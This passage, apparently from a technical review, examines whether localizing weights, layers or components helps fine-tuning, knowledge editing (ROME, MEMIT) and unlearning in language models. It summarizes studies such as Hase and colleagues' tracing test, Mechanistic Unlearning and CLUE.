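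Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because separate runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one query matrix, two runs both changed 58% of the weights that either changed, compared with 43% expected by chance. Some of this overlap could come from rounding, because small weights cross the rounding threshold most easily and every run starts with the same ones. When the researchers rotated a layer's matrices without altering what the model computes, the overlap fell to chance, but a rotation also changes which weights are small.

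Training runs that update the same weights may still change them in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that supervised runs converge on common directions in weight space, but reinforcement learning runs do not. It also finds that most of the changes are in the intermediate layers, which conflicts with the even spread that Mukherjee and colleagues observed.

### Weights that changed and weights that needed to

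Mukherjee and colleagues also restarted two training runs from the beginning and trained only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted runs did slightly better than the full ones, scoring 72.2% against 69.8% on a set of mathematics problems and averaging 41.9% against 40.3% on five other tests. Training the remaining weights was evidently unnecessary. However, the weights were selected from a finished full-model run, so the selection could not have guided that run, and the experiment had no control that trained a random set of weights of the same size. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance, so training can succeed with a substantially different set.

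Zhu and colleagues included a random control. They chose the trainable weights in advance from the structure of the pretrained matrices, without analysing any behaviour. Training only the half that contributed most to each matrix's strongest directions gave the slowest progress. Training the other half together with the smallest weights, about 70% of the total, followed the full run more closely than training a random selection with the same share in each layer, and reached comparable accuracy. The choice of weights therefore mattered even when the number trained was the same. But the aim was to reproduce a full-model update, and achieving that does not show whether the selection reduces collateral damage.

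LoRA provides another reason not to read too much into which weights full training changes. According to Zhu and colleagues, *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines, found that even rank-1 adapters can match full-model reinforcement learning. If a rank-1 update can work as well as a nearly full-rank one, then the changes made by full training are not the only ones that work. Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from each matrix's strongest directions, at three ranks and three learning rates. It gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at the higher learning rates.

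Developers cannot determine which weights to train from which weights changed during full-model training. Weights can change without contributing to the result, training other weights might have worked equally well, and the circuit behind a skill can move during training.

### Similar activations, different features

Activations can also look misleadingly stable. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the full Gemma 3 1B model on four separate tasks, including school mathematics and judging whether one sentence follows from another. After training on the sentence task, the activations at layer 22 of 26 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

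Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation into a few active features from a large dictionary. The resulting feature lists had a similarity of only 0.557. This is compatible with a cosine of 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length, which can push many features above or below their activation thresholds.

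Some of the disturbed features had no obvious connection to the task. Chopra moved the original activations along the main directions of change and listed the features that switched on or off most often. At layer 22, features related to computer code made up four of the 10 features listed for the sentence task (40%) and five of the 20 listed for mathematics (25%). These counts are small, and Chopra does not report how common code features are in the whole dictionary. The autoencoder was fitted to the original model and not updated, so it may describe a changed model less well. The experiment does not test whether the model got worse at writing code.

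Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of spread in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models trained on narrow material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice (training on the latter can also cause broader misconduct). On ordinary web text, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences over 10,000 samples. When they scaled up this average and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model responded to unrelated prompts with text resembling its training data. For example, the financial model recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

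An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't see the results identified it in 39%. The likely cause is overfitting. Every training document concerns the same subject, so a constant push towards it lowers the training loss. Minder and colleagues tested this by resetting the activations along the average difference to their original values. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

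Adding even one ordinary text for every ten training documents substantially weakened the traces. When the amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject, although one of the three models also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left few or no traces. These experiments varied the data, not which weights were trainable, so they are stronger evidence against narrow data than against full-model updates.

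### Superposition and interference

Superposition explains why a change meant for one purpose reaches others. Suppose an activation $h$ is a sum of feature directions $f_j$, each of length one, with strengths $a_j$. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, write the strength that the network reads along feature $i$ as

$$f_i^\top h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_i^\top f_j)$$

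The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference. The interference is zero only if every other active feature is perpendicular to feature $i$ or their contributions cancel. Features cannot all be perpendicular to each other in a layer that has more features than dimensions.

For example, three features can share two dimensions as $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (0, 1)$ and $f_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 3 has strength 0.5, then $h = (1.3, 0.4)$. The network's readout is 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3 for feature 1 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for feature 2, even though feature 2 is absent.

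The same overlaps spread the effects of training. Suppose a training prompt activates feature 1 and, incidentally, some of feature 2, giving $h = (1, 0.5)$. The update must add a vector $v$ to a weight matrix's output on this prompt. ROME's rank-one update with $C$ set to the identity does this with the smallest change to the whole matrix, but it also adds $(h^\top k)/(h^\top h)$ times $v$ to the output on any other input $k$. A developer could instead train only one of the matrix's two columns, each of which corresponds to one coordinate.

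| Input | Share of $v$, all weights trained | Only first column trained | Only second column trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt, (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 alone | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 alone | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Feature 3 alone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

All three updates are equally reliable on the training prompt. If feature 1 matters for the task, training only the first column improves generalization, protects feature 2 completely and reduces the effect on feature 3 from 0.8 to 0.6. It cannot eliminate that effect because feature 3 also uses the first column. Training the wrong column is much worse than training everything. Restricting the update helps here only when the right column is chosen, which is easy because features 1 and 2 happen to line up with the columns. Most features in a real network probably do not line up this way.

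Chen and colleagues argue that narrow fine-tuning also increases the overlaps. In varied pretraining data, two features rarely occur together, so the model benefits from keeping their directions nearly perpendicular. A narrow dataset repeatedly activates the task's features together, which reduces the penalty for merging them into one direction. If perpendicular features $f_a$ and $f_b$ merge into $(f_a + f_b)/\sqrt{2}$, an input that contains only $f_a$ comes out as $\tfrac{1}{2}f_a + \tfrac{1}{2}f_b$. The unwanted $\tfrac{1}{2}f_b$ then shifts the final activation and may raise a wrong token's score above the right one's. The theory assumes an idealized weight matrix with one row per feature, and the experiments measure changes in output, not the merging itself.

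### What freezing can and cannot prevent

The argument about localized training follows from splitting the weights into a trained set $T$ and a frozen set $F$. For a general input with activation $h_0$, the total shift is

$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in T} \Delta W_i h_0 + \sum_{j \in F} \Delta W_j h_0$$

Freezing makes the second sum zero, which removes any drift in weights that the task did not need, but the first sum remains. Under superposition, the weights in $T$ also carry features unrelated to the task, so training them disturbs those features no matter how carefully someone chose $T$. Chen and colleagues, who raise this objection, know the method unusually well because they proposed localized training in earlier papers.

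The study sorts existing remedies for lost capabilities into six families and tests one method from each on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 14 training tasks. The baseline updates the full model on the task data plus a sample of general data. Before training, the localization method, CLUE, selects half the weights to freeze. General accuracy is the average over 44 benchmarks not used in training. The last column of the table gives the mean difference from the baseline over all 42 model-task pairs, calculated from the published scores.

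| Family | Method tested | Limit predicted by the theory | General accuracy against baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the outputs near the original model's | PSFT | The penalty weakens learning of the task | +0.11 |
| Mix in general data | SMART | Rare features never appear in the sample | +0.32 |
| Make different tasks' weight changes perpendicular | KnOTS | Nonlinear functions mix them again | −2.99 |
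| Discard most of the weight changes after training | DARE | Each weight carries wanted and unwanted effects | −3.13 |
| Make different tasks' gradients perpendicular | DiFT | Protected directions use up the available space | +0.05 |
| Freeze weights by localization | CLUE | The trained weights still serve other features | +0.71 |

Localization did best of the six and beat the baseline in 38 of the 42 cases, usually beating it on the task as well. (KnOTS was trained without the general data, which may explain much of its loss.) But the gain of 0.71 points is small, and the experiment had no random control.

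Another measurement casts doubt on whether CLUE achieves its gain by reducing interference. Chen and colleagues counted the cases on general text in which the correct token outscored a rival before training but scored below it afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on school mathematics, the baseline produced 2.321 million such reversals and CLUE produced 2.322 million. On the two other tasks examined, CLUE was again level with the baseline or slightly worse. This count should have fallen if freezing half the network had substantially reduced interference.

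### The case for training every weight

The best-performing method in that study freezes nothing. Chen and colleagues' AEGIS loss restricts changes in the model's outputs, while every weight remains free to move. For a correct token $j$ and a rival $k$ with scores $z_j$ and $z_k$, it uses the normalized margin

$$\rho_{j,k} = \frac{z_j - z_k}{\|W_{U,j} - W_{U,k}\|\,\|h\|}$$

where $W_{U,j}$ is the vector that turns the final activation $h$ into the score for token $j$. Before training, the method records these margins on general texts. During training, it adds a penalty when a margin drifts too far from its original value, after allowing for a shift common to all rivals, or when the rival overtakes the correct token. Ordinary training on a text names only the correct token, whereas this penalty protects its margin over each of the others.

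By the same calculation as in the table, AEGIS gained 1.86 points of general accuracy over the baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B with school mathematics, it scored 73.9% on the task and 68.3% on the general benchmarks, compared with 71.4% and 66.8% for the baseline and 72.3% and 66.9% for CLUE. It also reduced the number of reversals from 2.321 million to 1.546 million, but used about 27% more computation. The study did not test AEGIS combined with localized training, which would show whether freezing adds anything once the outputs have this protection.

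Changing the training texts may be even simpler. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They ran dozens of settings of each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills, so a badly chosen learning rate could not determine the result. Reinforcement learning left performance on six older benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting.

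Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model's outputs on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variance in the language models and 96% in a small image network. In the image network, where they tested many alternatives, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence low because it trains on answers the model already tends to give. Supervised fine-tuning can also keep it low with suitable targets. In the image network, training on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

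This is consistent with the tiny gain from PSFT, which penalizes divergence directly, because a penalty works against the training target. Chen and colleagues calculate that with a penalty of strength $\beta$, training settles at roughly $1/(1+\beta)$ of the target distribution plus $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the original. If $\beta$ is 0.25 and the model originally gave the desired token a probability of 0.1, training stops at about 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Targets already close to the model's own outputs avoid this compromise and require no decision about which weights to freeze.

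## Does the layer where a fact is located predict the best layer to edit?

ROME and MEMIT edit layers with large average tracing effects, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model recalls it. Hase and colleagues tested this assumption by checking whether individual facts with stronger tracing effects at a given layer were easier to edit there, and found almost no relationship.

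### The test on 652 facts

The experiment used about a tenth of CounterFact. Hase and colleagues kept the 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, because a fact the model doesn't know has no location to find. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token as the tracing effect of the middle layer. Many facts had their largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for ROME and MEMIT. Some peaked at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. (Hase and colleagues number the layers from 1, so layers 4 to 9 are the ones that MEMIT calls 3 to 8.)

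They then used ROME to give each fact a false answer, editing layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28 one at a time. They measured success with the rewrite score.

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so tracing effect accounted for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Facts with stronger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

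### What the explained variance measures

Hase and colleagues also pooled the edits from different layers and used regressions to predict the rewrite scores. R² is the share of the variance in those scores that a regression explains. A regression that used only the edited layer, and so predicted that layer's average score, had an R² of 0.947. One that used only the tracing effect had an R² of 0.016. Using both gave an R² of 0.948, so the tracing effect explained only another 0.1% of the variance once the layer was accounted for.

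The R² of 0.947 for choice of layer probably reflects a single bad layer, rather than showing that editing succeeds only at carefully chosen layers. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, layer 28. The published prediction errors imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, and eight layers averaging 0.98 and one near zero would by themselves produce about 0.31. Without layer 28, the R² would probably be much lower.

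This ceiling also limits how much tracing, or any other predictor, could explain, because edit success varies little between facts when nearly every edit succeeds. The overall score, which averages success on the edit, on paraphrases and on similar subjects, is a fairer test of tracing because it varies more within each layer. But tracing did no better on that score. R² was 0.618 for the choice of layer and 0.003 for the tracing effect, and at most layers the facts with stronger effects scored somewhat lower.

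### Edits that resemble tracing

Inserting a false answer differs from tracing, which restores a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They also added three editing methods: MEMIT over five layers, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. Both fine-tuning methods capped how much each weight could change. For each problem, the table shows a method for which the tracing effect added most to the prediction. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

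| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Method | R², layer alone | R², layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original test) | Answer "Sweden" | Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | ROME | 0.294 | 0.310 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.643 | 0.646 |
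| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | Fine-tuning, five layers | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | Fine-tuning, five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |

For erasure, the tracing effect added at most 0.003 to R². This is the most surprising result, because a developer who wants to remove a fact has an obvious reason to look for where the model stores it.

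Fact forcing is the closest match to tracing, since both start from a noised subject and try to recover the true answer. In this task, facts with stronger tracing effects were noticeably easier to edit at many layers. The tracing effect alone had an R² of about 0.10 for the two fine-tuning methods. But the choice of layer already accounted for much of this, so adding the tracing effect improved the prediction by only about 3 percentage points. A developer would still do better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer. Fact forcing also has little practical use, because nobody needs a model to answer questions about subjects hidden by noise. It does show that tracing predicts editing better when the two tasks are similar.

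### Checks on other models and measures

Hase and colleagues also found a weak relationship in GPT-2 XL, where tracing added at most about 2 percentage points, again for fact forcing. On the zsRE question set, R² was 0.795 for the layer and 0.042 for tracing. Restoring ten layers at a time instead of five made almost no difference, and neither did measuring the effect only at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its edit. Setting MLP outputs to zero, a different localization method, predicted edit success no better than tracing did.

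They also considered whether the tracing effects were so spread out that any edit would land on a layer that held part of the fact. To test this, they selected the 74 facts with effects concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, the tracing effect still raised R² only from 0.927 to 0.929.

Hase and colleagues also measured collateral damage. For the score on similar subjects after ROME edits, R² was 0.011 for the layer, 0.003 for tracing and 0.015 for both, so neither choosing a layer nor tracing the fact would have done much to protect those subjects. For another measure of damage, they had the unedited model write five short descriptions of each subject and checked how much worse the edited model predicted them. By this measure, later layers were generally better to edit, whereas the other scores generally favoured earlier ones.

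These tests all use single edits and short English prompts. They don't measure what happens to a model's other skills after thousands of training steps, which is the main concern in ordinary fine-tuning. Tracing might still help limit damage over a long training run, even if it fails to find the easiest layer to edit.

### Why ROME works away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong enough edit at one layer can outweigh the support that five or ten other layers, before or after it, give to the old answer. They summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test this explanation, and they note a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so where information enters the residual stream should matter.

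A case study in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that edits override stored facts. It converted GPT-2 XL's residual stream into word predictions at every layer. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of "South Africa" appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. If the edit had rewritten the stored fact, the new answer should have appeared at about the same layer as the old one. The earlier appearance suggests that ROME inserts a separate, stronger signal, although this is only one example.

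On this account, locating a fact and changing it are different problems, so tracing results can be correct and still not help in choosing where to edit. An edit can also succeed at a place that has no special connection to the behaviour, as Wang and Veitch found with randomly chosen attention heads.

### Single facts and averages

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer from the average trace over many facts, and that average can still be useful when individual traces are not. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, to edit every fact at every layer. They then compared the best layer for each fact with one fixed layer for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, editing at the fixed layer produced the intended answer 98.7% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 99.95% in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 100% for the best layer for each fact.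 Even a perfect method for locating individual facts could therefore have added only 1.3 points of reliability in GPT-2 XL. On WikiBio, a set of longer biographical texts, the possible gain in GPT-2 XL was larger, from 82.6% to 89.0%.

Datta and colleagues also included a random control. The zsRE scores below combine success on the edit, paraphrases, related questions and unrelated prompts. The last column shows their own method, which chooses one layer using the gradients for the old and new answers on a small sample of facts.

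| Model | Random layers | Layer chosen by tracing | Layer chosen by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

Tracing beat random choice in all three models, so the average trace seems to contain some information about where to edit. However, the random figure is the mean of only three layers and could easily have been higher or lower. The combined score also hides differences in side effects. In Gemma3-12B, the layer chosen by gradients was more reliable than the one chosen by tracing (95% against 86%), but it preserved behaviour on unrelated prompts much less well (77% against 94%).

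How well the average tracing effect predicts editing success may depend on the model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of predicting the next one. Across layers, the rank correlation between average tracing effect and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

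### Whether facts have a fixed place

Tracing can hardly find the right layer for a fact if the fact has no fixed location. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that the knowledge-neuron thesis, which holds that a fact is stored in a handful of MLP neurons, is an oversimplification at best. They used the method for finding these neurons to study grammar in BERT, an older language model, and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it did the same to "scattered", which only tends to appear with plural nouns. Changing the neurons also reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

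Their tests of ROME support a similar point. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. These failures are stronger evidence about ROME, which edits the key of only one phrase, than about where the model stores facts. A model could store a fact in one place for each direction or wording.

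Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for the neurons behind several phrasings of each fact and measured how many recurred. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of the facts had largely different neurons for different phrasings under all three search methods. The share was 42% in GPT-2, and both figures depend on a chosen cut-off. For facts with largely different neurons, erasing those found with one phrasing scored 0.34 on that phrasing but only 0.04 on the others. Erasing the neurons for all the phrasings raised the score on the others to 0.40, but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. The researchers propose that the neurons belong to the query, not the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use.

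Results for whole layers are unstable in the same way. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 of GPT-2 XL, depending on the wording. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the strongest effects in GPT-J are at layers 2 to 4 for a rule's formula or description, and at layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of the rule.

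The location also depends on which words the experimenter corrupts. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, added noise to the words for the relation, such as "is located in", instead of the subject. The trace then pointed to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. When they used ROME to edit GPT-J through the relation, the edits succeeded on 100% of the relation tests but only 31% of the entity tests. Edits through the entity succeeded on 91% of the relation tests. Wei and colleagues infer that models store entities and relations separately. The traces alone don't establish this, because noise on different words removes different information, and the model may process that information in different layers even if it stores the fact only once.

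*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) also provides evidence for precise locations. It identifies individual neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to particular entities, and using several neurons per entity instead of one brought only marginal gains. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one dataset, with two prompts per entity. Also, a neuron that identifies a subject does not necessarily store the facts about it.

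Some kinds of localization can still help when locations are unstable. Niu and colleagues accept the tracing results of Hase and colleagues but reject their suggestion that understanding a model better may not help to change it. They expect more from methods that look beyond the MLPs. In later trials on facts, a different kind of localization reportedly helped. Chen and colleagues improved their results by selecting neurons that scored highly and consistently across phrasings. For facts with unstable neurons in LLaMA3-8B, erasure with this selection scored 0.30 on the other phrasings and raised perplexity by only 9%. They did not compare these neurons with a random set of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right neurons and how much from changing fewer.

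## Trials on facts: editing and erasing them with chosen, random or all components

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. A more direct test is to train the chosen components and compare the results with training random ones. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, ran this test on facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and found that the selection method mattered a great deal. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested three other selection methods and found that random selection did better.

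Both studies cover unlearning, which means training a model to lose specified knowledge. Unlearning only has to remove the old answer, not install a new one as an edit does. Researchers call the material to remove the forget set and the material to keep the retain set.

### Fact lookup and output tracing

Earlier interpretability work suggests that a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. In the first, which Guo and colleagues call fact lookup, early MLP layers add information about the sport to the vector at the athlete's name. In the second, which they call attribute extraction, later attention heads and MLPs carry that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

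Causal tracing and attribution patching score a component by its effect on the model's final output, so Guo and colleagues group them as output tracing. They expected output tracing to favour the extraction components, which act directly on the answer. Training only those components might change the answer to "LeBron James plays the sport of" while leaving "basketball" in the residual stream, so a differently worded question could still elicit it.

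The selections partly matched this expectation. For an edit of 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected components containing 60% of the parameters in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing was more balanced, selecting 30% of the extraction MLP parameters and 36% of the lookup MLP parameters.

To find the lookup layers for sports, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they trained the MLPs in those layers. Probes need a small set of possible answers, which CounterFact doesn't have, so for that dataset they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only the signal passing from one component to another. They first patched each component's direct path to the output to find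 the extraction components. Then they patched the paths from each MLP to those components and kept the MLPs that shifted the score gap between the right and a wrong answer by more than 0.02. The CounterFact selection is therefore causal localization, while the sports selection shows only where the information becomes readable.

### Edits that carry over to multiple-choice questions

The sports dataset has 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. In one task, Guo and colleagues changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes to another of the three. In another, they changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf. They also edited 16 or 64 CounterFact facts at once, or 64 facts in four successive batches. They trained the model to give the new answers, answer correctly about other facts, and predict ordinary text well.

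The lookup, output-tracing and random selections all had the same number of parameters. The lookup MLPs for 16 CounterFact facts contained 1.13 billion parameters, more than a tenth of the model. Further controls trained random MLPs, all MLPs or every component.

All the selections of components did about equally well on the prompt format used in training, but they differed on multiple-choice questions. After the athlete edits, only training the lookup layers led models to choose the new sport at a meaningful rate. That rate was more than 40 percentage points above the alternatives in the main comparison, which included causal tracing and training all components. Guo and colleagues report that training the lookup layers also beat the random and all-MLP controls on these questions.

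Training the fact-lookup components also gave the best results on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact, with slightly less damage to similar subjects. Random components did better on paraphrases when the edits were made in batches. When the edit changed every athlete in a sport to golf, most selections performed about equally, with fact lookup slightly ahead. A model can do that task by learning a single rule, such as replacing basketball with golf, so training may not need to change what the model has stored about each athlete.

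The effects of the controls are clearest in a separate unlearning task, where the model had to forget that basketball players play basketball but still remember other athletes' sports. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Components trained | Basketball players still correct | Same, multiple choice | Other athletes correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
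| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Everything | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Both forms of output tracing left far more knowledge accessible than training everything. Fact lookup improved on training everything, but by a much smaller margin of 8.6 points on the multiple-choice questions and 1.8 points on MMLU. If these questions offered the same four sports as the editing tests, guessing would score 25%. A score of 11% would then mean the model avoids the right answer, which is different from not knowing it.

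The random run barely learned the task, possibly because of its learning rate, so it does not show how much the interpretability added. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for fact lookup, causal tracing and training everything, and found that the best value depended strongly on the selection. In Gemma-7B, for example, the best rate for changing basketball players' sport to golf was four times higher for fact lookup than for causal tracing. They did not tune the rate for the controls, but used the causal tracing rate for the random selection and the fact lookup rate for the random MLPs.

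To control the size of the edit more strictly, Guo and colleagues also learned which individual weights to set to zero within each selection, instead of training the weights, and compared selections with the same number of weights removed. Edits to the fact lookup selection again transferred best to multiple-choice questions. On CounterFact paraphrases and similar subjects, they found no significant differences between selections.

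### Retraining on half the facts

A relearning test measures whether removed knowledge returns after training on part of it. Guo and colleagues retrained the models whose knowledge of athletes' sports had been edited, using the true sports of half those athletes, and then tested them on the other half. The retraining lasted 20 steps and used rank-512 LoRA adapters on every linear matrix. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so recovery on the second half suggests that the information was still in the weights.

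The models edited through causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the removed knowledge, while those edited through fact lookup recovered about 20%. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so the 20% may not reflect any surviving knowledge. However, Guo and colleagues describe the runs that trained random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model as "competitive" with fact lookup. This is therefore stronger evidence against causal tracing than for choosing components by interpretability.

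The test was uninformative on the other tasks. After the whole-sport edits, every selection recovered completely, because learning that half the golfers really play basketball reveals that the rest do too. After the CounterFact edits, no selection recovered more than 7%.

Guo and colleagues also applied probes to the edited models. After output tracing, probes still recovered the original sport from the early layers, with peak accuracy of almost 100%. After fact lookup, they detected the new sport earlier and more consistently. Part of this contrast follows from the design, because training only late components cannot change the activations in earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, training everything, all MLPs or random MLPs gave probe results similar to those of fact lookup.

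### Random value vectors against chosen ones

Lee and colleagues tried to make LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct forget a tenth of TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They used three published methods to rank the models' value vectors, each of which is the outgoing weights of one MLP neuron, by relevance to this tenth, the forget set. One of the methods, WAGLE, combines the gradients of the losses on the forget and retain sets. They then trained the top 10% of each ranking, and three random draws of 10%, to make the answers in the forget set less likely.

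An unlearning method can always remove more knowledge by doing more damage to the model, so they compared whole trade-off curves. They mixed the original and trained weights in different proportions to get models at many stages of forgetting. At each stage they measured how much of an answer the model has to see before it can complete the rest. A model that needs the first quarter scores about 0.75. The area under the curve is larger when the model loses the forget set and keeps the retain set. They also measured TOFU's forget quality at the point where general performance had fallen to 95% of its original level. Values closer to zero are better, and the starting values were about −20 for LLaMA and −21 for OLMo.

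| Value vectors trained | LLaMA, area | LLaMA, forget quality | OLMo, area | OLMo, forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Choosing vectors at random gave the best result in every column. Some margins are tiny, such as 0.529 against 0.525, but a method that found the right vectors should have beaten random choice somewhere. The study did not train the full model for comparison, so it tests how components are chosen but not whether restricting the update helps.

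This contrasts with the method's reputation. In *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) rate ten families of methods. Only the family that locates components before unlearning, which includes WAGLE, scores "high" for both preserving other abilities and forgetting robustly. Without a comparison with randomly chosen components, a good rating is only weak evidence that the choice of components matters.

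Imperfect localization might explain the null result, but studies with planted facts have produced conflicting evidence. Lee and colleagues found no benefit even from knowing the true location, while Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit in *LACUNA*.

### CLUE: components to forget and components in conflict

The localization methods that Lee and colleagues tested each produce a single list of important components. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CLUE* that such a list mixes components that matter only for the forget set with components that also matter for the retain set. CLUE finds a separate circuit for each set and works out how the components in each circuit combine.

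Suppose that a harmful answer requires components A and B together, and a useful skill requires A. Changing B alone removes the answer and spares the skill, so B is a component to forget. If either A or B can produce the harmful answer alone, both have to change, and A is in conflict. CLUE writes all these conditions as one logical formula and uses a standard solver to find an assignment with as few conflicts as possible. (The paper calls the components neurons, but they are MLPs and the matrices of attention heads.)

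Training then has two stages. The first updates the components that matter only for the forget set, using only the forget loss for one pass through the data. The second updates the components in conflict, which matter for both sets, using the forget and retain losses together for five passes. Components that matter only for the retain set, or for neither set, stay frozen.

Chen and colleagues tested CLUE on erasing hazardous biology knowledge, hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and toxic answers. They paired each target with each of four skills to retain, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The table shows the published biology scores, averaged over the four pairings. The full-model run uses preference optimization, which CLUE also uses and which was the best of three unrestricted methods.

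| Run | Weights changed | Hazardous biology | Retained skill | Seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 62.4% |
| Full model | 100% | 38.4% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| WAGLE | 90% | 38.8% | 63.7% | 45.5% |
| CLUE | 56% | 36.8% | 72.9% | 47.6% |

CLUE erased slightly more of the target knowledge than the full-model run and preserved much more of the performance on other benchmarks. Its scores on those benchmarks still fell by nearly 15 points. The full-model run's scores fell almost to the level of guessing, roughly a third, so it may have been a weak baseline.

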